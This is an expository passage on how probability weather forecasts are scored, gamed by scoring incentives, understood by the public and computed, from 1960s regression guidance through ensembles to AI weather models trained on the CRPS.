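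Murphy and Winkler recommended training forecasters in probability, educating the public with a brochure and other material, and encouraging forecasters to think in probabilities about all the weather, even where the published forecast had to be categorical. They did not propose changing the scoring. That makes sense if forecasters hedged because they expected the public to misread the probabilities, since teaching the public to understand them would remove that reason.

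### Competing with the computer

The service's managers had to decide what to do with the scores. *Probability forecasting* (1980), a memorandum mainly for forecasters, also covered points relevant to management decisions about a probability programme. By then each office could measure its forecasts against computer guidance, and much of the later argument was about that comparison.

Sangster and Manker complained in 1986 that typical verification reports gave separate results for the guidance and the local forecast, without showing what happened when the two disagreed. They proposed a table with a cell for each combination of guidance and local forecast. In his own trial, Sangster lowered the guidance's 10% to 0% on 29 occasions, and it rained on six of them. Tables like this could show an office's strengths and problems, but Sangster and Manker thought a breakdown by individual forecaster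 might be too detailed to be worthwhile.

Sangster and Manker also described ways of coping with the scores that had little to do with forecasting. At one northern office, where light snow fell for most of Sangster's February visit, he heard that forecasters had little skill in telling a trace from 0.01 inch, so they followed the guidance in such cases. He and Manker also suspected that weather observers might give in to a gentle push from a forecaster to change a trace to 0.01 inch, or the reverse. They gave no example of this, but no scoring rule can protect against a forecaster who influences the recorded outcome. They estimated that raising the threshold to 0.04 inch would remove about two-thirds of the borderline cases. This would also spare forecasters the demoralising experience of departing from the guidance and scoring worse because of a hundredth of an inch.

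Colin, a forecaster at the Boise office, made a more radical complaint in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages "Hedging", and a Possible Remedy*. He concluded that comparing forecasters' scores with the guidance's score pushes them to hedge toward the guidance. If the guidance gives a 50% chance of rain, it scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who says 0% beats the guidance by 0.25 if it stays dry but loses to it by 0.75 if it rains.

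The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The forecaster can't affect the guidance's score, so subtracting it leaves the best forecast unchanged. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects to beat the guidance by 0.16 if they forecast 10%, 0.15 if they forecast 0%, and 0.12 if they forecast 30%.

Colin's remedy would have created the problem it was meant to solve. It would have credited forecasters with the square of their departure from the guidance when they moved in the right direction, and deducted the same amount when they moved in the wrong one. Suppose the guidance is 30% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%. Forecasting 40% has an expected score of 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.002, while forecasting 0% has an expected score of 0.09 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.018. The forecaster would do best by forecasting 0%, despite believing that rain is *more* likely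 than the guidance indicates.

Colin's better point was that ranking forecasters by their gains over guidance is only fair if they faced similar guidance. On a dry day, a forecaster who lowers the guidance's 30% chance of rain to 10% improves on its score by 0.08, while one who lowers 50% to 40% improves on it by 0.09. The second forecaster gains more despite giving the worse forecast, because the guidance left more room for improvement.

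Averaging Brier scores rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, but counting how often they beat a competing forecast can reward them for reporting something else. In 2012 the service's national Weather Prediction Center (WPC) published Brier scores for its rain probabilities and its percentage improvement over guidance, along with a "winning percent" against the guidance. If each forecast counts as one contest, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% when the guidance is 30% should forecast less than 30%, because that wins whenever it stays dry, which the forecaster thinks is 60% likely.

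### The wet bias in commercial forecasts

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) examined rain probabilities from The Weather Channel, whose cable network reached more than 87 million US households at the time. Bickel and Kim recorded the forecasts on the channel's website daily from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. They started with one city in each state, then dropped eight where the weather station was too far away or at too different an altitude. The remaining 42 cities provided about 169,000 forecasts, for the same day and up to nine days ahead.

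Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were badly calibrated. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain, its most common same-day forecast, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day probabilities averaged 23.2%, although it rained in only 18.0% of the periods. From April to September the gap was wider, at 26.2% against 17.6%. Meteorologists call this overforecasting of rain a *wet bias*. The same-day forecasts still had a skill of 36% over climatology, so they were informative to anyone who knew how to correct them.

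The popular explanation for the bias toward predicting rain is that people don't mind a nice day when the forecaster predicted rain, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. The statistician Nate Silver gave this explanation in a 2012 article, which Robert Sharp's *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) quotes. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts didn't have this bias "we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) reports that Eric Floehr, a forecast analyst Silver consulted, had found that both The Weather Channel and AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain, while the National Weather Service's forecasts matched the actual rainfall more closely.

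A small change to the Brier score shows what this incentive would do. Let unexpected rain cost the broadcaster *k* times as much as an equally unexpected dry day. A broadcaster who believes the chance is *q* then minimises *kq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and the best probability to state is

*p* = *kq*/(*kq* + 1 − *q*).

Under this formula, a broadcaster with a *k* of about 4.3 would forecast a 20% chance of rain when the true chance was 5.5%. But the same broadcaster would forecast 40% when the true chance was 13%, and The Weather Channel's 40% forecasts were well calibrated. Anger at unexpected rain can explain the pattern only if people get angry mainly after forecasts that suggested it would stay dry.

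Bickel and Kim, who had worked closely with Rose to understand the company's procedures, offered a more mundane explanation. Human forecasters at The Weather Channel changed the probabilities only indirectly, by editing the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the numbers that would fit the new words. Since any probability up to 29% counted as dry, the software seems to have treated all of them as nearly equivalent. This explains the errors at low probabilities better than a general fear of complaints does, though Rose's remark suggests that the company had little reason to fix them.

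The Weather Channel deliberately avoided 50% forecasts because it believed users would take them as an admission of ignorance, according to *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011). Yet where it rains about 22% of the time, 50% is more than double the usual chance. In the 2004–06 data, the site's eight-day-ahead forecasts were less accurate than climatology, and they gave a 60% chance 4,082 times but a 50% chance only 95 times.

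The 2011 study was much larger, with almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. It covered the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and another private company, CustomWeather. The table shows its next-day results beside the earlier ones.

| Next-day forecasts | Average forecast | Rain observed | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06, October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% | +1.4 |
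| Weather Channel, 2004–06, April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% | +6.4 |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10, October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% | +3.2 |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10, April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% | +0.6 |
| Weather Service, 2008–10, October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% | −1.7 |
| Weather Service, 2008–10, April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% | −3.0 |

By 2010, the wet bias had almost vanished from The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in the warm season, where it had been worst. It remained in the cool season and at eight and nine days ahead, while forecasts for three to seven days ahead were slightly too dry. CustomWeather's forecasts were too dry at every range. The two studies used different stations, however, and the second left out same-day forecasts, for which the first had found that rain followed 5.5% of the 20% forecasts. For California and Nevada, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) report in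 *TWC West* that rain followed 16% of The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts across all ranges from one to nine days.

The Weather Service's dry bias is partly an artefact of the study counting every blank forecast as 0%. The Service's website left the probability blank when it was zero, and usually when it was 10%. Even so, its next-day forecasts had more skill than The Weather Channel's, 47% against 42% in the cool season and 36% against 33% in the warm season.

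Not every broadcaster exaggerated. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* cites a 1988 comparison by Driscoll, who found that television forecasters' rain probabilities were not much different in accuracy from the Weather Service's at a small number of US sites.

### Forecasts examined only after disasters

Studies like these score dry days as well as wet ones, but public criticism of forecasters usually begins after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed 309 people. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Three years later Italy's Supreme Court acquitted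 the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official.

A forecaster who expects to be judged in this way has a reason to exaggerate. Imagine 1,000 days, on 100 of which the chance of a destructive storm is 20%, and on the other 900 only 1%. About 29 storms will occur. An honest forecaster states these probabilities, while an alarmist says 90% every day. Their average Brier scores are:

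| | All 1,000 days | The 29 storm days only |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.025 | 0.746 |
| Alarmist | 0.787 | 0.010 |

An inquiry that examined only the storms would conclude that the alarmist had predicted them and the honest forecaster had understated them. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, comparing an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one, which was the same forecast plus two and a half standard deviations. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, against 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The extremist also did better on those outcomes when both forecasts were full probability distributions evaluated with the logarithmic score.

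They note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The forecaster then scores best by multiplying the believed probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to sum to 1, which is the same formula as the broadcaster's. If reviewers look into every disaster but only one quiet day in ten, *k* is 10, and a forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 10% scores best by saying 53%. If reviewers never look at quiet days, the forecaster scores best by always saying 100%.

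Selective review misleads people even when every forecaster is honest. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the managers check the demand forecasts only for days when this happens, they will find that those forecasts were too low, even if the shop's forecasts were well calibrated over all days.

The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes. In the simulations, when the forecaster could foresee most of the variation, the ideal forecast scored best even on the extreme outcomes.

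Lerch and colleagues suggest grouping cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. In the storm example, a reviewer would find about 20 storms in the 100 days to which the honest forecaster gave a 20% chance, but only 29 among the alarmist's 1,000 forecasts of 90%.

Institutions that care most about extremes can also use proper scores that emphasise them. For a quantity such as rainfall, one such score adds up the Brier scores for exceeding each of a range of high thresholds. It is calculated on every occasion, so a false alarm on a quiet day still counts. With the thresholds set in the top 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecast scored 0.018 in the simulation and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. However, a forecaster who knew only the climatology scored 0.019, almost as well as the ideal. In a separate simulation, when the weights covered only the far extremes, the ordinary logarithmic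 score was much better than the weighted scores at identifying the true distribution.

Both remedies require a record of every forecast, including those for days when nothing extreme happened. The weighted scores also require probability forecasts. For forecasts that give only a single value, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes without rewarding exaggeration.

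## Whether the public understands a chance of rain

The usual objection to probability forecasts is that the public doesn't understand them. This worry led some US government forecasters to shade their numbers, and by the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted the National Weather Service to stop publishing rain probabilities. They cited surveys in which many people could not say what "a 30% chance of rain" referred to. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues replied in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980) that, as far as they knew, none of these surveys had checked whether people understood the older wording, such as "rain likely", any better.

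### Misreading the event and misreading the number

Murphy and his co-authors separated two mistakes that the surveys had combined. People can misread the *event*, for example by thinking the forecast is about rain anywhere in the area rather than at any one point. They can also misread the *number*, for example by taking 20% to mean that it won't rain. Replacing percentages with words could help only with the second mistake.

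Seventy-nine people in Eugene, Oregon, received a questionnaire in May 1979. One question was about what event a 30% precipitation forecast referred to, and another was about what event "precipitation is likely today" referred to.

| Event chosen | "30%" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at any one point (correct) | 39% | 28% |
| Rain somewhere in the area | 56% | 44% |
| Something else | 5% | 28% |

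The gap between 39% and 28% is not statistically significant, so the study does not show that percentages make the event clearer, but it suggests that percentages weren't causing the confusion.

People did much better on questions about the number. Asked what a 20% forecast meant, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain. Another 21% chose rain on "exactly" two of ten similar occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". For an 80% forecast, 90% chose the right answer, but this question was very easy. On about half the questionnaires, the right answer just repeated that there was an 80% chance of precipitation. On the rest, the right answer was a 20% chance of no precipitation, and 87% of those respondents still chose it.

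The sample was small and consisted mostly of students recruited through an advertisement in a campus newspaper. In earlier trials of the questionnaire in four other towns, 51% of 236 people chose the correct event. Murphy and colleagues wanted a larger, representative survey. Meanwhile, they recommended that the Weather Service keep issuing probabilities and teach the public what event they refer to. Some forecasters also used other definitions and needed the same teaching.

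### The missing reference class

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast means. They offered three meanings: rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. They counted the last as correct.

| City | People | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular meaning |
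|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days (about two-thirds) |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third of people chose "days", and people there most often picked it as the least appropriate meaning. Familiarity with rain probabilities explains little of this. Forecasts in Amsterdam had included them for 27 years by the 2002 survey, yet its residents did no better than people in cities with less exposure. Across individuals, the correlation between exposure and choosing "days" was only 0.2.

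Gigerenzer and his co-authors blamed a missing *reference class*, the set of cases that the 30% is a share of. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have them, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Weather forecasts also omit the reference class, and official explanations sometimes give the wrong one. On its website, the Dutch weather service explained a 10–30% chance of rain as "almost nowhere" and 30–70% as "in some places". The website of Sirmione, an Italian lakeside town, defined the percentage as the chance of rain somewhere in the region, the answer marked wrong in Eugene.

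The two studies differ on what information the public lacks. For Murphy, a 30% forecast expressed a forecaster's confidence about one day, so people only needed to know which event it described. Gigerenzer and colleagues objected that a forecaster's accuracy can only be measured over many days, so forecasters should specify which days they mean. Their suggested explanation describes calibration without using the term: there will be at least a trace of rain on three out of ten occasions when meteorologists make this prediction.

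The surveys can't settle the question because they offered different wrong answers. In Eugene, only four of the 79 respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. Most of the others who answered incorrectly chose rain "somewhere in the area", an option the five-city survey did not offer. Gigerenzer and his co-authors noted that the two popular answers in Eugene were also longer and more carefully explained than the others.

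Small changes in wording can greatly affect which meaning people choose. In a 2008 US survey, Morss, Demuth and Lazo asked the same people two versions of the question. The "days" meaning attracted 29% in one version and 19% in the other, and only 7% chose it both times. Juanchich and Sirota discuss this result in *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018). They suspected that people rejected "days like tomorrow" because the phrase is awkward and hard to picture. When they replaced it with rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", more people chose the correct answer.

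Their result may overstate how many people understand a chance of rain. In a pilot study with 121 people, 60% took the new wording to refer to computer simulations, as intended, but 29% took it to refer to forecasters. Some people could therefore have picked the answer counted as correct while believing that three forecasters in ten expected rain. Some people in New York and Berlin also misread the forecast this way.

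Misreading the event may also matter less than these percentages suggest. In the five-city survey, people said how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% among those who chose "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". People who thought rain was certain somewhere or at some time would therefore take an umbrella at only a slightly lower chance of rain.

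### Decisions with and without probabilities

Experiments can test whether people act more sensibly when they know how uncertain a forecast is. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006), 51 students at Pennsylvania State University managed an imaginary road maintenance company for three months of 30 nights. Salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. Leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week. To maximize expected profit, a student should therefore have salted only when the chance of freezing exceeded 50% on a Saturday or 10% on a Wednesday. The students could exchange their tokens from one randomly chosen month for money.

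Everyone saw the same temperature forecasts, and the groups differed in what they knew about the likely error.

| Information besides the temperature | Expected monthly profit (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all nights | 14,180 | 46.4 |
| Likely error each night | 15,590 | 32.0 |
| Likely error each night and chance of freezing | 15,840 | 33.8 |

Students who knew the forecast's likely error each night made decisions with 10–12% more expected profit and about 30% less variance. Also telling them the chance of freezing made no significant difference. The groups' actual profits were nearly identical, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens, because chance differences in the weather cancelled out the gains from better decisions. This is a good reason to judge decisions by their expected profit, as the experimenters did.

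In *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty* (2009), Roulston and Todd Kaplan then asked students in Britain to use five-day temperature forecasts to choose the more likely of two outcomes. Students who saw only a single expected temperature chose correctly 68.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who also saw the range of uncertainty, according to Mylne's review for the UK Met Office, *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (2023). Most of the gain came on questions designed so that the range would help.

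Students may be better with numbers than most people. The Met Office therefore supported an online game in which more than 8,000 players decided when and where to sell ice cream. Players who saw the probability of rain scored better on average than those who did not, and especially better than those who saw only a weather symbol. A specific figure such as 40% also worked better than a label of high, medium or low.

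But probabilities do not improve every decision. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had University of Washington students play a longer version of the road-salting game. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $6,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Some students saw only a temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group received a computer's advice based on the 17% rule, without the probability or an explanation. The game lasted 120 nights, and the forecast errors were twice as large in one half as in the other.

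The table shows results for students who received the more accurate forecasts first. The shortfall is how much worse their decisions were than the best policy, in expected dollars per night.

| Information | Shortfall | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted at 10–16% chance (unnecessary) | Did not salt at 17–23% chance (too risky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
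| With percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With "days like this" | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Knowing the probability reduced the shortfall by about a third. But at a 17–23% chance of freezing, students who saw percentages left the roads unsalted more often than those who saw only the temperature. Those who reported using a cutoff for the percentage put it at about 31% on average, so they seem to have understood the number but set the cutoff too high. At a 20% chance of freezing, not salting has an expected cost of $1,200, even though it is the cheaper choice on four nights out of five.

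The overall benefit also depended on the order of the forecasts. Among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the type of information made no significant difference to their decisions. Early bad experience apparently discouraged people from relying on the forecasts, even when they included an honest statement of uncertainty.

In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the computer's advice to some students with arithmetic and to others with an analogy to coin tosses. Neither explanation significantly improved their decisions or their trust. A third experiment combined advice with probabilities, which reduced the expected cost per night from $1,121 with the temperature alone to $1,034 with percentages and $1,054 with frequencies. LeClerc credits the combination with encouraging students to salt when the chance was low but high enough to justify it. The error rates give little support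 for this, since students given advice and a percentage failed to salt on 60% of such nights, compared with 55% for those who saw only the temperature.

### False alarms and trust

A warning based on a low probability will usually be a false alarm, even when it is good advice. Forecasters fear that false alarms will make people stop listening. One suggested remedy is to warn only when the probability is higher. LeClerc tested this in another version of the game, later published in LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best threshold was 20%, and the computer advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

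| Threshold for advice | False alarms | Freezes missed | Expected cost, advice only | Expected cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Average trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer. But trust did not reliably reflect the quality of the advice. Students most trusted advice based on the 40% threshold, although it missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and they followed it less closely than advice based on the 20% or 30% threshold.

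Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly improve decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold improved both decisions and compliance, but the increase in trust was not quite statistically significant. The test of false alarms was fairly weak, since even the most restrained advice was wrong more than half the time. In real hurricanes, some residents give earlier false alarms as a reason for staying, but most people who evacuate unnecessarily say they would evacuate again.

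### The hurricane cone

A map can show uncertainty without making clear what event the probability refers to. The US National Hurricane Center's "cone of uncertainty" shows where the centre of a storm will probably go. The Center has traditionally drawn it from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of its recent forecast errors, so the storm's centre will be outside the circle for a given hour about a third of the time. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead.

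Many people instead take the cone to be the area in danger. They may conclude that the storm will grow as the cone widens, or that anyone outside it is safe, although wind, rain and flooding often extend well beyond it. Others look only at the line down the middle. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa Bay, but the storm came ashore farther south, near Punta Gorda. The landfall surprised many residents even though it was inside the cone.

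Forecasters can draw a set of possible tracks instead. Studies that Mylne summarises generally found that these displays make people more aware of unlikely outcomes, but may distract some from the outcome forecasters consider most likely.

### Where the evidence conflicts

*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger et al., 2022) reviewed 327 studies and concluded that ordinary people can use probabilities, and generally make better decisions with them, if forecasters present them well. Mylne came to the same view. Researchers agree much less on how to present probabilities well.

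The argument about reference classes is a reason to give the chance of rain as a frequency, such as "3 in 10", rather than a percentage. But LeClerc found no significant difference between the two formats, and Ripberger's review found studies favouring each. In a small British study that Mylne cites, 90% of students liked percentages and 33% liked frequencies.

Studies also differ on whether explanations help. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues found that only about half of people knew what a 20% chance of rain meant, and that adding the chance of *no* rain significantly reduced their mistakes (University of Washington, *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts*, 2009). Juanchich and Sirota, however, judged that new formats and explanations had generally brought slight improvements at best. *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn,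 2021) reported that the benefits of numerical probabilities do not depend on higher education. Ripberger's review found that less numerate people rely more on the story around a forecast, and recommended giving words and numbers together.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that describing probabilities in negative terms can itself hinder communication. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews on risk communication, found that most of those reviews came from the health field and that the evidence leaned towards North America and Europe. Its conclusions may therefore not apply everywhere, or to every kind of risk.

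The most consequential conflict in the evidence concerns unlikely but dangerous weather. Ripberger's review found that adding probabilities to forecast maps makes people in high-risk areas more likely to say they would protect themselves. In LeClerc's game, stating a chance of about 20% made students less likely to take a precaution that was worth its cost. The map studies mainly measured what people intended to do, whereas the students paid for each precaution and saw on most nights that they hadn't needed it. LeClerc suggested telling people how many times more likely than usual a rare event is, but in medicine that format can lead people to take unnecessary precautions.

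## Computed probabilities, from ensembles to AI weather models

When the Weather Bureau introduced rain probabilities in 1965, forecasters estimated them using their own judgement. By 1972 a computer was calculating separate probabilities for the whole country, and by 2026 AI models could issue a new set of global probabilities every hour.

### Correcting a model's output

The statistical idea is older than the computer. *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, a history by Glahn, who helped build the US system, starts in 1905, when a researcher named Besson used 21 winters of Paris records to work out how often it rained under each combination of pressure and wind direction. In the 1950s the Travelers Research Center in Connecticut popularised a more flexible method, regression. Its researchers coded each past occasion as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then fitted an equation that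 predicted this number from earlier observations. The prediction serves as a probability, although it sometimes falls below 0 or above 1 and has to be reset to 0 or 1. Ordinary regression minimises squared error, which for outcomes of 1 and 0 is the Brier score, so the researchers were fitting their equations to a proper score from the start.

Numerical weather models, which calculate the future atmosphere from the laws of physics, seemed likely to provide better inputs than the day's observations. But the early ones predicted pressure patterns and winds high above the ground, not rain in a particular city. William Klein of the Weather Bureau fitted equations relating observed upper-air patterns to the weather beneath them, then applied the equations to predicted patterns as if the predictions were perfect. In a 1948 study of winter rain in the Tennessee Valley, his method chose the right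 category about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only a quarter of the time with forecasters' predicted maps. According to Glahn's *Statistics in Hydrometeorological Forecasting*, rain probabilities made this way also varied as much at long range as at short range, when they should have settled toward climatology.

Glahn's answer was to fit the equations to the model's own past forecasts, a method known as *model output statistics*. If a model's three-day forecasts have been only weakly correlated with rain, the regression gives them little weight and the probability stays close to the long-run frequency. The method needs a long archive of forecasts from one model, but in the mid-1960s the models kept changing, and Glahn's managers had no interest in collecting such an archive. He and Dale Lowry adapted two simple existing models instead, and forecasters received the first product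 in June 1968. National rain probabilities followed on 1 January 1972. Local forecasters in the 1980s were trying to beat this kind of guidance.

### From one forecast to fifty

Some days are much harder to predict than others, because small errors in the starting conditions grow faster in some weather patterns. In 1969 Edward Epstein, who had proposed quality control for the Bureau's rain probabilities, suggested forecasting a whole distribution of future weather. His main method used equations for the average and the variance. To check the equations, he drew many starting points at random, in proportion to how likely each was, ran the model from each one, and averaged the results. Wilks notes that this check is essentially how weather centres make probability forecasts today, using a set of runs called an *ensemble*.

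Fifty runs take about fifty times as much computing as one, and more than two decades passed before weather centres had the computing power to do this routinely. The US National Meteorological Center and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, both started operational ensembles in late 1992. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, later settled at about 50 runs, or *members*. Forecasters can turn members into a probability just by counting them. If 15 of 50 members have rain at a given place, the chance of rain there is 30%.

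These probabilities are usually overconfident if taken literally. The members share the flaws of one model, and their starting points rarely cover all the uncertainty about the current weather, so the members agree with one another more than with the actual weather. Forecasters check for this by dividing the ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average. A ratio near 1 is good, and a lower one means overconfidence. Suppose the spread is 1°C but the typical error is 2°C. If errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble gives about a 2% chance that the day will be more than 2°C warmer than the ensemble's average, when the real chance is about 16%. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's newest weather model, reports that ENS was still overconfident about whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall in six hours. Statistical correction can widen the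 spread, so the 1972 method remained useful after ensembles arrived.

By the 2000s the US had far more information about uncertainty than it gave the public. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, argued in *Completing the Forecast* that no forecast is complete without a description of its uncertainty, and urged the Weather Service to take the lead in providing one. An American Meteorological Society committee published an implementation plan in 2011. Some specialised products changed. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) began issuing the chance of strong winds at individual places in 2006, and local offices later added ranges for snowfall. But the everyday forecast still gives tomorrow's temperature as a single number next to the chance of rain, much as Murphy and Winkler found in the 1970s.

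### Scoring a whole distribution

The Brier score deals with one event at a time, but a temperature forecast implies a probability for every threshold: at most 20°C, at most 21°C and so on. In the same year as his ensemble proposal, Epstein published the *ranked probability score*, which adds up squared errors across a set of ordered categories. Murphy showed that it was proper. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends it to every possible threshold. If *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and *y* is the actual outcome, then

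CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*,

where the bracket equals 1 if *z* is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Suppose four members predict 18, 20, 21 and 25°C, and the temperature reaches 24°C.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability of being at or below | What happened | Squared difference | Times width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20°C | 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 20 to 21°C | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
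| 21 to 24°C | 75% | 0 | 0.5625 | 1.6875 |
| 24 to 25°C | 75% | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | | 2.125 |

The CRPS is 2.125°C. A shortcut gives the same answer by taking the members' average distance from the outcome (3.5°C) and subtracting half their average distance from one another (1.375°C), counting each member's zero distance from itself.

For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error, so it can be used to compare ensembles with single forecasts. A single forecast of 21°C, the average of the four members, would have scored 3. If the temperature had reached only 22°C, the single forecast would have had the better score, 1 against the ensemble's 1.125. But if the four members' temperatures were equally likely to occur, the ensemble would score 1.375 on average and the single forecast 2.

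ECMWF converts the CRPS into days in some of its published headline scores. One is how many days ahead the ensemble can predict temperature about 1.5 km up before its skill over climatology falls to 25%. Another does the same for rain, with a threshold of 10%. A gain of half a day over ten years means more to the governments that fund the centre than a change in the second decimal place of a score.

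### Why AI forecasts were blurred at first

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics. Developers trained most of the early ones to make a single forecast that minimised squared error. This works poorly when the weather could develop in two different ways. If a band of storms will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, forecasting 10 mm for one town and none for the other gives a total squared error of 0 or 200, so 100 on average. Forecasting 5 mm for both always gives 50. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 5 mm in both towns, which cannot happen and looks blurred on a map.

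*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes blurring as a common but physically unrealistic way for such models to lower their error. A model can avoid blurring by generating many sharp possibilities. Google DeepMind's GenCast does this with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it over many steps into a plausible map of the weather 12 hours later, then repeats the process out to 15 days. Starting from different noise produces a different member of the ensemble. GenCast was the first AI model to clearly outperform ENS. Its developers reported in 2024 that it had more skill than ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

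Alet and colleagues then trained a successor directly on the CRPS. From the same starting weather, the model makes two forecasts with different random inputs. At each place, its training penalty is their average error minus half the distance between them, a version of the shortcut that corrects for an ensemble of only two. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, forecasts of 18 and 23°C get no penalty, because the outcome lies between them. Forecasts of 22 and 24°C get a penalty of 2, the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The model cannot avoid the penalty by always making one forecast far too low and the other far too high, because it draws the two independently. If it draws them from too wide a range, both often land far from the outcome on the same side. The average penalty is lowest when the range matches the real uncertainty.

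This successor had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets, by 6.5% on average, and produced each forecast eight times as fast. Its spread was close to its typical error at all lead times. Because the training penalty is calculated separately for each place, the model could have produced incoherent maps, with neighbouring towns in different weather. But it also beat GenCast on averages and maximums over larger areas. Alet and colleagues suggest this is because just 32 random numbers drive all the variation in each step of a forecast, so the easiest way for the model to get every place right is to learn how places vary together.

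ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, which began running in July 2025, uses a related training score. The best recent comparison comes from a competitor, DeepMind. Rasp and colleagues compared AIFS ENS with DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3's CRPS was about 10% better in the first week for conditions above the surface. AIFS ENS did well on rain against both ENS and DeepMind's previous model. The test lasted only six weeks, and the two models' forecasts were checked against slightly different estimates of the actual weather.

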